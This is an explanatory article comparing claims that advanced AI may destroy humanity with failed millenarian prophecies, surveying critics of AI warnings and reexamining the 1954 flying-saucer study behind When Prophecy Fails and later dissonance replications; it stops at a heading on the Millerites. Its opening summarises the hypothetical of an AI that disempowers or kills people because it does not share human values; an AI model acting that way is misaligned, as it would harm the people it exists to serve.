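# Comparing AI doom predictions with failed prophecies and millenarian movements

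## What is the comparison, and who makes it?

Critics often compare people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy humanity to religious movements that predicted the end of the world and kept believing after the date passed. The comparison has appeared in conference talks, investors' essays, podcasts, newspaper columns and the remarks of a White House adviser. A new wave of it came in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning. The comparison can be a claim about how often past predictions failed or a claim about how a community behaves. These claims need different evidence, but critics usually make both in the same paragraph.

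### AI doom claims and millenarian movements

An AI doom claim is the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its best-known statement is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who rejects the book's conclusion, listed its premises in a 2016 talk, also titled *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words. Thinking minds exist and arise from ordinary physics, so building one is possible in principle. Nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level. Computers are still far from their physical limits, and they work on a scale of microseconds where brains need hours. A machine with almost any goal would also find it useful to improve itself, because greater ability would help it reach that goal. If these premises hold, a machine that reached human ability could pass far beyond it in a short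 time. The danger depends on the further premise that the machine has no reason to share human values unless its designers manage to give it those values. Without them, it may treat people as obstacles or raw material.

The claim has supporters inside the industry. In the spring of 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). Around that time it became common in Silicon Valley to ask people for their p(doom).

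A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 percent. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, and more than 10 percent for Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. Hinton's and Hubinger's figures measure slightly different things, since Hubinger's covers extinction within a decade and Hinton's covers "catastrophe" with no end date.

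A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most intellectual work as well as a person can. It is separate from a forecast of catastrophe. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he shortened his timeline, having earlier thought general AI was decades away, and he gave his odds of disaster as a separate number. Someone can hold a very short timeline and a p(doom) close to zero, as many investors in AI do. In the comparison with prophecy, a missed date for the arrival of powerful AI is therefore a different kind of failure from a missed date for the end of the world.

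Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually with salvation for a chosen group. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars also apply it to movements outside Christianity. Not all millenarian movements set a date, but those that do risk disconfirmation, in which an event, or the absence of one, contradicts a prediction. The standard example is a small American group that expected a flood and a rescue by extraterrestrials in 1954. Neither came, and the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues built an influential theory on what the members supposedly did next (Kelly, 2025).

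### How the comparison developed

Jokes comparing computer enthusiasts' beliefs to religion are older than today's AI systems. In some Protestant traditions, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up to heaven. The phrase "rapture of the nerds" applies this idea to the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human understanding, and to the hope that people might then upload their minds and never die. By 2012 the phrase was familiar enough for the science fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross to use it as the title of a comic novel. It mostly mocked people who hoped machines would save them, and accusations of apocalyptic fear became prominent later.

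Cegłowski combined the two in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He answered Bostrom in two ways. One was a set of eleven objections to the argument itself, some of them half joking. He argued that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can increase without limit. He also argued that a great advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control, and gave the example that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. Another objection was that the AI systems that worked in 2016 improved by taking in more data and had no part they could adjust to make themselves smarter. That objection depends on the systems of its day.

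Cegłowski then imagined strangers in robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years, with arguments so good that an hour's talk leaves the listener convinced. He called weighing those arguments the inside view. Someone taking the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that this is a cult whatever its arguments are. He admitted to being easily persuaded, and borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of "epistemic learned helplessness", a policy of distrusting convincing arguments after learning that one cannot tell good ones from bad.

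Cegłowski argued that belief in superintelligence, seen from outside, is "a form of religion", and that the nickname "nerd Apocalypse" is accurate. That December, a science fiction writer who had used the same ideas in fiction shared the talk with a wider audience on Boing Boing (2016), describing the ideas as an irrational belief system. Cegłowski himself did not dismiss every warning of total destruction. His talk opens with the physicists who asked, before the first atomic bomb test, whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. He called this "a legitimate concern" and noted that they settled it by calculation. He objected that nobody understands minds well enough to do the equivalent calculation.

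Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the scholarly term "millenarian" to the comparison in a much-read essay of June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult with all the hallmarks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult". He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI terms in square brackets. The coming transformation of society became the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that alone can change the world became bans on AI and airstrikes on data centers. The purified world in which believers are rewarded became a world with AI bans, where believers are at least credited with having been right. This last substitution is somewhat forced, because the devout in the definition gain a new world, while the people Andreessen describes mainly want to keep the present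 one.

In the same essay, Andreessen also argued that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, that AI doom claims are unscientific because nothing could falsify them, and that some people make them for money. He divided reformers into "Baptists", who believe what they say, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the rules that Baptists win. The writer Alan Jacobs, who thinks there is no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, nevertheless objected in notes on a copy of the essay that shouting "cult" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill us.

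Public interest in AI doom fell in 2024, and the comparison next drew wide attention as a political label. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, is most closely associated with the phrase "doomer cult". The phrase appears in the headline of a CNN story, Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*, about a speech in Washington in June 2025. Sacks's remarks quoted in the story are about jobs, not extinction. An AI company's leader had just warned of unemployment as high as 20 percent, and Sacks did not believe it.

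Sacks had explained his view at more length a few days earlier on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts, in the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Sacks first granted that a superintelligence beyond human control is a legitimate worry. He then argued that a network of organizations with shared funders was inflating such worries beyond the evidence to bring about global regulation of AI. By November 2025 he was calling this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) summarized as an alleged $1 billion plot.

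This accusation differs from the one in Cegłowski's talk, although both use the vocabulary of cults. Believers who explain away a failed prophecy interest psychologists because they are sincere, while a lobbyist who spreads fear to win regulation may not be. Andreessen's Baptists and Bootleggers account allows for both kinds of person in one movement, but evidence that somebody took money does not show that the same person holds a millenarian belief.

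### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lichtenberg counted more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

Replies came quickly, and many cited earlier predictions of doom. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial of 11 September, compared Coxon's sentence with one it attributed to the climate activist Greta Thunberg, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the following decade, and with President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s.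 On 20 September, Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cited Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who told the English in 1014, while Vikings overran the country, that the world was nearing its end. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), a column in late October, described "the end of the world is nigh" as one of humanity's oldest catch cries.

Sacks told CBS News that the reaction was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and he suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston agreed that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, but argued that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks on those warnings for self-interested reasons.

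The critics have different aims. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors who want AI to develop quickly and with little regulation, and Andreessen wants people to stop worrying about it. Other critics distrust the technology companies and regard talk of doom as a kind of advertising. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism so exaggerated that it advertises the power of the product. Similarly, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball describes the story of AI destroying humanity as one that the industry itself has imposed on the public. Both Jones and Ball want people to worry about AI's present harms.

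Others looked to religion to explain why Coxon's warning spread, but Lichtenberg used Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so on this account Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

### Four arguments that critics run together

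The track record argument is the simplest. People have predicted the end of the world many times and the world is still here, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too. The Issues & Insights editorial, for example, says Coxon's warning would be concerning if there had not been so many others. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) uses the same history more carefully. It asks why so many people expect technology to destroy civilization, and it grants that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be evaluated separately.

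Critics who argue this way count different kinds of failures. The editorial counts doomsday predictions on any subject, from population to oil. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball counts predictions by people who work in AI, most of which he says have been wrong. Jones does much the same and includes optimistic forecasts, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years. We can learn little about whether AI researchers are good forecasters from a long list of failed apocalypses, or about apocalypses from technology executives' bad forecasts.

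Critics who make the psychological argument say that when a predicted date passes, believers who have staked their reputations on the prediction will explain the failure away instead of giving up the belief. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* applies this to the physicist Max Tegmark and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says that their income, fame and status now depend on "selling doom", which gives them an incentive to "double down repeatedly".

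That is an argument from incentives, and it is weaker and more ordinary than the theory the comparison with prophecy usually calls to mind. *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger and his colleagues about a flying saucer group, proposed that disconfirmation itself can drive committed believers to seek converts. Critics of AI doom claims seldom use the book in any detail, and neither Cegłowski nor Andreessen mentions it. An unsigned web entry, You On AI's *Leon Festinger*, does apply the theory to AI by name, but it is a slight source and covers the whole public dispute about AI in 2025 and 2026, enthusiasts included. The word "cult" is much more common. It appears in the title or headline of the CNN story, the All-In episode and the Issues & Insights editorial, none of which relies on Festinger's theory. A critic who wanted to apply the theory seriously would have to pick a dated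 prediction, show that the date had passed, and then find out whether the people who made it changed their minds or sought recruits.

The irrefutability argument is about the claim itself rather than its supporters. Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* argues more bluntly that no experiment or evidence can affect the predictions, because when they miss, the people who made them "just move the timeline". Its example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years, whose authors later said that their timelines had grown somewhat longer.

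The argument that doomsday predictions can't be proven wrong is hard to reconcile with the argument that they have always failed, and critics who use both rarely explain how they fit together. A prediction can have failed only if events could show it wrong. The natural reply is that a dated forecast can fail while the general claim behind it survives with a new date. But this reply depends on the difference between a timeline and a forecast of catastrophe, which the phrase "move the timeline" blurs.

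Most people who say "cult" have the resemblance argument in mind. It holds that the community around AI risk looks like a sect, and that this is a reason to distrust what its members believe. Cegłowski's version, which he headed "Religion 2.0", is still among the fullest. In his account, the imagined AI is omnipotent, omniscient, and either benevolent or the Devil. The faithful need money, and they must act at once because the fate of the world is at stake. He also counted four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. His conclusion was partly a warning about character. He asked what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe such things, which is a fair question even if the beliefs are true.

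The same argument can also apply to optimists. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) uses "cult-like beliefs" to describe the conviction that the industry is about to build an all-knowing machine able to solve every human problem. Maréchal finds this conviction in SpaceX's pitch to investors, where the believers are the people buying the shares.

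## What did When Prophecy Fails report, and does it hold up?

Leon Festinger and his fellow psychologists Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter researched *When Prophecy Fails* by posing as believers to join the flying saucer group. They reported that the failure of its prophecy led the secretive group to seek converts eagerly. For nearly seventy years, the book was the standard evidence that a failed prediction can leave people more convinced than before. Kelly argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using the researchers' own notes, that the book's main claims are false and that the researchers knew it.

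### The flood predicted for 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, practised automatic writing, which is writing in the belief that a spirit or other outside force is guiding the hand. She thought her messages came from beings on other planets, one of whom was Jesus. In 1954 the messages warned that a great flood would devastate much of North America before dawn on 21 December, and that spacemen would collect the believers shortly before it began.

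Martin's most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian, both former Christian missionaries. They ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult in East Lansing, Michigan, and spread her messages there. Charles Laughead sent two announcements of the flood to editors and publishers in August and September. The researchers, already interested in failed prophecies, learned of the group from a Chicago newspaper story and joined it along with several paid observers. By December some members had left jobs or studies, or given away possessions. Charles Laughead lost his post for pressing Martin's teachings on others too aggressively.

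The first rescue was due on 17 December. A caller who gave his name as "Captain Video" told Martin that a saucer would land in her backyard at four that afternoon. The researchers took this for a practical joke, but the group removed all metal from their clothes and waited. When no saucer came, they decided it had been a rehearsal. A new message promised a saucer at half past one that night, and they waited until half past three.

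On the evening of 20 December they gathered again, expecting a visitor at midnight who would lead them to a spacecraft. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and prepared stamped envelopes as passports. Nobody came. By about four in the morning the group had tried several times to explain this and failed, and Martin was crying. At a quarter to five she wrote down a new message saying that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The researchers called it the Christmas message.

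The group had turned most reporters away until then, but now its members telephoned the newspapers themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside the house and hoped for a late landing, while some 200 rowdy spectators looked on. Within days the police were looking for Martin and Charles Laughead. Martin fled the area because she feared the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children, and the group scattered. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter reported that most of the committed members nevertheless kept their faith. They speculated that a more effective group might have used the failure to start a movement.

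### The theory and its five conditions

Cognitive dissonance is, according to Festinger, the discomfort people feel when they hold conflicting beliefs, and it pushes them to reduce the conflict. Someone who has prepared for a flood that never comes can reduce it by giving up the prophecy. If that is too painful, they can look for an explanation that saves the prophecy, but they may find the explanation hard to believe alone. New converts make it easier, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. *When Prophecy Fails* therefore predicted that believers would sometimes do more to win converts after a prophecy failed.

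*When Prophecy Fails* predicts this only under five conditions. The believer must hold the belief with deep conviction, and it must affect how they act. They must also have taken an important step because of it that is hard to undo, such as leaving a job. Both the conviction and the commitment make the belief hard to abandon.

The third condition is that the belief is specific enough for events to refute it, and the fourth is that the refutation occurs and the believer recognizes it. These two conditions put pressure on the belief. A prophet who predicts great changes without giving a date avoids that pressure, because no particular day can prove the prediction wrong.

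A person who meets these four conditions is committed to a belief but faces evidence against it, and may either keep the belief or give it up. The last condition, social support, is supposed to determine which. An isolated believer will probably accept the evidence, while members of a group can reassure one another and try out a new explanation on people who want it to be true.

*When Prophecy Fails* proposes that its theory could account for much larger movements, including the Millerites, who expected Christ's return in 1844, and the Sabbateans, whose supposed messiah converted to Islam. It also suggests that the theory might explain the missionary zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion. Because the theory predicts more recruiting after a prophecy fails, Martin's group would support it only if they recruited little before 21 December and much more afterwards.

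### Recruiting before the flood date

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar with a doctorate in political science, read *When Prophecy Fails* out of personal interest. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly recalls noticing that the book described the group as rarely proselytizing in one chapter and, in the next, introduced a publisher its members hoped would print their teachings. Kelly then went through a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, along with UFO magazines of the period. Kelly's article appeared online in November 2025 and in a 2026 issue of the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*.

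The two books that Festinger wrote or co-wrote about the case describe one brief effort to attract followers, in August and September 1954, and then a retreat into secrecy. Kelly found a much longer campaign. In April, Martin was writing down messages that told her to gather friends and share what she learned. In May, Charles Laughead wrote in a magazine called *Roundhouse* about a message promising a mass landing, almost certainly one of Martin's. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's August letter published it, but *Roundhouse* printed it in September, with a notice of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. A second letter followed in October. Martin's messages had also told Lillian Laughead to send copies to every flying saucer club in the country that she could reach.

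The researchers' notes describe recruiting in person as well. In notes written before the flood date, Festinger and Schachter watched Laughead and others try to recruit five teenage boys, who heard that only 144,000 people would be saved. The two psychologists called it "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids." Martin complained that the police were following her because of her work with high school students, and almost immediately added that her job until the flood was to bring in new followers.

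Kelly also compares how the book treats two visits. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to the door selling cemetery plots. *When Prophecy Fails* treats this period as one of minimal proselytizing. On 18 December, Martin lectured a visiting Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The book uses this conversation to illustrate how much energy the group was now putting into winning converts.

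Some of the archival evidence is less decisive than it looks. Riecken's note mentioning "a great deal of proselytizing" dates from 18 December, and another note, about Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants", dates from the 19th. The saucer had already failed to appear on the 17th, so a defender of the book could count this activity as a response to that disappointment. Kelly objects that this moves the date of disconfirmation to suit the theory. The evidence from April to early December predates the 17th, so this dispute doesn't affect it, and it is enough to refute the claim that the group barely recruited.

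Nobody measured recruiting, so it is harder to say whether it rose. The group certainly went from avoiding reporters to calling them. Kelly suggests that the members had been too busy preparing for their journey to talk to a mocking press, and afterwards wanted to give their own side. That is plausible but, like the book's explanation, it is a guess about motives.

### Brother Henry and the Christmas message

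The archive shows that the group's members regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, although *When Prophecy Fails* presents its authors as observers who influenced the group as little as they could. At a meeting in November, the members sat in meditation until he arrived, and Martin introduced him as "Brother Henry" and asked whether he had a message for them. In early December she told him that no one was to contradict him. He played along by claiming to belong to two mystical brotherhoods. He wrote in his notes from that visit that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had had a message to bring.

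On the night of 20 December, after the midnight visitor did not come, Riecken pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed. When Martin offered a message to explain the failure, he mocked it and walked out of the house, and Charles Laughead followed. Riecken confessed to doubts and begged for help. Laughead answered with a long speech about everything he had given up. "I've cut every bridge," he said, and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside, thanked Laughead and said his doubts were gone. Festinger wrote that Martin "brightened up fantastically" when she saw him and started writing the Christmas message.

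This sequence comes from notes that Riecken and Festinger made at the time, so there is little reason to doubt it. Kelly's further claim that Riecken drove the whole episode, including the message, is a reasonable inference, but Martin had already tried one explanation before Riecken returned, and she might have found a better one without him. Kelly also writes in the abstract that Riecken admitted to having "precipitated" the study's climactic events, but the note Kelly relies on records only that he had precipitated "quite a scene" inside the house.

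Laughead's speech is awkward for both sides. He connects his refusal to doubt with the sacrifices he has made, as the theory would predict of someone who has given up a lot for a belief, and Riecken took this as confirmation. But Laughead was speaking to a revered figure who had just pleaded for reassurance, so nobody can tell what he would have said unprompted.

### The other observers' inventions

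The paid observers interfered too. Elizabeth Williams, assigned to watch the Laugheads, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood. After seeing how much the flood impressed people, she made more of it in later tellings. Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams also pretended to do automatic writing and passed on supposed messages from space to a member she disliked. These were serious disturbances in such a small group, where, according to The Debrief, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

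Kelly writes that Riecken, too, fabricated psychic messages, but the incidents in the article mostly show him claiming a spiritual rank. The clearest case of faked messages is Williams's. After the flood date, for instance, Riecken announced that he was the "earthly verifier", who would compare the members' accounts with what the space beings already knew. This persuaded everyone to sit for an interview. He used the same authority to examine a box of Martin's sealed prophecies, which he then closed with a magical seal and handed to Don Salzman, a paid observer. In the book, a believer called "Mark" has the box and will not break the seal even to get his own papers out. When Prophecy Fails presents his reluctance as an example of surviving faith, but if the archival account is right, it never happened.

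Williams and Nall also obstructed a child welfare inquiry. Charles Laughead's sister was worried about his children, and a psychologist from the university came to the house. Williams told the psychologist about the secret study and said that the psychologist's superiors supported it. One of those superiors later told the psychologist to drop the case. This is a serious ethical charge, but it has little bearing on whether belief survives a failed prophecy.

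### What Martin and her followers believed afterwards

The book says that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads stayed "firm, unshaken and lasting." Kelly says that Martin recanted, citing an interview published in 1955 in *The Saucerian*, a UFO magazine. Martin told its editor that she had not really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a coming cataclysm.

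"Recanted" is a strong word for the first of these statements. Revising a prediction means saying it was wrong and changing the forecast or the belief behind it. In 1955 Martin and Laughead instead reinterpreted what the rescue was supposed to have been, as Festinger's theory predicts committed believers will do. Martin's later remark in Arizona is closer to revision, because in it she gave up setting dates. But neither of them seems to have used the 1955 interview to defend the Christmas message or to win anyone over to it, which counts against the book.

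Kelly's evidence for the following decades is mostly a lack of efforts to defend or spread the prophecy. Martin took the name Sister Thedra and channeled messages for new students until her death in 1992. Her followers compiled her teachings in twenty-four volumes, none of which defends the flood prophecy or the Christmas message. Kelly corresponded with a later practitioner who had attended one of Martin's gatherings but did not recognize the story. The Laugheads kept writing and speaking about UFOs. Kelly found no formal recantation from either of them, but also no attempt to spread the failed prophecy.

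Such a long silence is good evidence that Martin stopped preaching the prophecy, but weaker evidence of what she privately believed, because people also avoid talking about episodes that embarrass them. Kelly points out that Lillian Laughead published an article on alien footprints in February 1955 without mentioning the flood. This is very weak evidence, because she may have written the article before the predicted date or only days after.

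The evidence that the group collapsed is stronger. Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, noted that it had no leadership and no visible recruiting. A young follower at the house where Martin was hiding said that the younger people felt let down. Members gave Martin money for her escape, though Ray did not see this as support for the sect. The best evidence in *When Prophecy Fails* of lasting belief among ordinary members is fairly thin by comparison. One woman, for example, was still writing to Martin in January to ask for messages.

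Festinger and his colleagues blamed the collapse on the police and the threat of the mental hospital, while Kelly thinks the failed prophecy ended the belief. The records are not enough to fully separate these causes. The legal trouble drove the members apart, which removed the social support that, in Festinger's theory, believers need to keep their faith after a prophecy fails. Most of the followers are still known only by pseudonyms, so the conclusion that none of them kept a lasting belief is again an inference.

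Readers can check one of Kelly's charges by comparing two published books. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that 33 people attended the East Lansing meetings, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven had doubts and eighteen could hardly be called members. It also describes several followers who drifted away before the final deadline. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote of a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" and whose conviction did not seem to waver after the prophecy failed. This later account leaves out the doubters and the followers who drifted away.

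Kelly concludes that the misrepresentation was deliberate. The notes show that the researchers recorded facts that their book omits or contradicts, but not why they left those facts out.

### Replies to Kelly

Some readers accepted Kelly's whole case. *When the Book About When Prophecy Fails Fails*, in Christian Scholar's Review, calls the original study a "con job." Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, was more reserved. He told The Debrief that the infiltration had always been troubling, but that Kelly focused too narrowly on proselytizing and could have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He also doubted that the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks.

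Kelly's article anticipates the point about UFOs. Festinger and his colleagues never said that the Millerites should have given up Christianity in 1844, only their belief about the date and the movement built on it. By the same standard, Martin's continued belief in aliens should not count as the survival of her prophecy. That is fair, but in May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer, this time because a rival psychic had predicted one. Although the prophecy of December 1954 had been abandoned, the family still held the outlook that had made it believable, and they acted on it again within five months.

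*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), by Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends the theory against a New Yorker article that questioned whether cognitive dissonance is real. Eddie Harmon-Jones is a psychologist who has published on dissonance since the 1990s. They correctly note that the theory never said belief always intensifies after a prophecy fails, or that it stays intense forever, but *When Prophecy Fails* did claim that Martin and the Laugheads kept their faith.

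A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, noted the irony that, on Kelly's account, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, explained the failure away and went out to win converts. That would make the researchers a better example of their theory than the flying saucer group was. The comparison is imperfect, because the theory is about people who persuade themselves, and people who knowingly publish something false are deceiving others. The same commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of AI doom claims, had relied on the book in an essay about group beliefs, so critics of AI warnings are not the only people who need to reconsider it.

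### Testing the general theory

Cognitive dissonance theory can be right even if the story that made it famous is wrong, because most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory experiments unrelated to prophecy. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, explains that Festinger's version was broad, but researchers soon narrowed it to attitude change after people act against their own views. Several of them came to treat free choice as a necessary condition.

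The most common procedure is induced compliance, in which an experimenter gets people to write an essay for something they oppose and then asks their opinion of it. Those who felt free to refuse cannot easily blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will reduce the discomfort by moving their opinion towards the essay. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students argued for an alcohol ban on campus. The effect of choice was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students.

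Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, with changes. Laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them after exclusions. The unwelcome proposal was a rise in tuition fees at nearly all of the 39 sites. The experimenters instructed one group to write arguments for it. They reminded a second group that taking part was voluntary and asked for their agreement before having them write the same kind of arguments. The third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other university policies. All three groups then rated the proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favor).

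| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the proposal afterwards (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the proposal, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Argued for the proposal, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 |

Students who received the reminder felt freer, but it made no difference to their opinions. The two groups that argued for the proposal differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Writing the arguments did have an effect, though one that psychologists consider small. Students who argued for the proposal in the free-choice group disliked it less than those who wrote about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations.

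The students who argued against their own views also reported more discomfort and inner conflict, which fits the theory. But in the free-choice group, those who felt the most discomfort ended up the least favorable to the proposal, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort were driving the change. Vaidis and colleagues urge caution here because they did not design the study to examine feelings. They also mention the simpler explanation that people who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for something may persuade themselves.

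Defenders of the theory have focused on the students who were instructed to write their essays. On average, these students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so perhaps they also felt responsible for their essays and changed their minds for the same reason as the others. Harmon-Jones adds that two reanalyses of the data found more attitude change among students who felt freer, and that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 paper had worked.

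Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails* (2024). They agreed that one failed procedure does not disprove the theory. But they found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though people in the low-choice group had felt even freer. A correlation between feeling free and changing one's mind may also have other causes. For instance, students with strong opinions may feel less free to argue against them and also be less likely to change them. The team listed about a hundred earlier experiments, many with only ten to twenty-five people per group. None were preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly fixed their analysis in advance. The team warned that the theory may become impossible to refute if every failure gets a new explanation, a complaint Andreessen makes about AI doom claims.

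The argument continued in 2025, when Harmon-Jones and four colleagues published advice on carrying out valid replications. A critical blog post, Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, responded that journals still report far more successes than such small studies could plausibly produce. *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) defended a finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, expressed different attitudes to Vladimir Putin after writing an essay for or against him, and that the shift was larger when it had ostensibly chosen which essay to write. Harmon-Jones suggests that this may be the best proof of the effect in humans, since the model learned from human writing. But that writing includes many descriptions of dissonance experiments, so the model could have learned the pattern from those.

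None of these experiments tests the claim about failed prophecies. A student who writes about tuition fees for five minutes hasn't spent months committed to the position and has no fellow believers, and nobody measures whether the student seeks converts. A 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson comes closer. He gave Christians an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. According to Harmon-Jones, those who accepted the article as true later believed more strongly in Jesus's divinity. This is evidence that belief can intensify after disconfirmation, but the readers decided whether to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment also concerns only belief, while the prediction that made Martin's group famous was about recruiting.

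### What a critic of AI warnings can still use

Critics should stop citing the 1954 group as evidence that people recruit harder when their predictions fail. Other groups provide little evidence for this either, as Kelly argues in a separate review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). Some smaller observations from this research are still usable.

One point is that people who have given up a lot for a belief can find it harder to doubt, as Laughead himself said. This gives some support to the argument from incentives, which applies equally to an investor whose fortune depends on AI being safe. Incentives help predict how readily someone would admit a mistake, but not whether they have made one.

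The replication suggests that arguing for a position makes people slightly more favorable to it. Years of public advocacy might have a larger effect of the same kind, both on people who warn about AI and on people who promote it. This is speculation, because the experiment measured a shift of only about half a point on a nine-point scale, minutes after the task.

Martin and the Laugheads also dropped a date but kept the beliefs behind it, and a critic can look for the same pattern among AI forecasters whose timelines have failed. Keeping a general belief after a specific prediction fails is sometimes sensible. A geologist who wrongly expects a volcano to erupt this year has no reason to conclude that it is extinct. Martin had less justification, because the flood date and the rest of her teaching both came from her own messages, so the date's failure was a reason to distrust the rest. A critic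 who makes this comparison needs to show that AI doom claims depend on the failed timelines in a similar way.

The five conditions remain useful for deciding what to look for. Festinger and his colleagues were right to start observing before the predicted date, because testing their theory requires a record of what people believed and how much they recruited up to then. They had to go undercover to get that record, and they changed the group by doing so. AI forecasters publish their predictions under their own names, often with dates and probabilities, so a critic can collect that record without infiltrating a group.

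## What happened in other groups when a predicted date passed?

Scholars have studied several other groups whose dates passed, and their conclusions depend partly on whether they measured belief, membership or proselytizing (trying to win new believers). A group can keep its beliefs but lose most of its members, or keep its members but stop looking for new ones. Festinger's theory made predictions about belief and proselytizing, while the common claim that religious groups "survive" a failed prophecy is mostly about membership. A group can survive in this sense with very few of its original believers.

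### The Millerites and 22 October 1844

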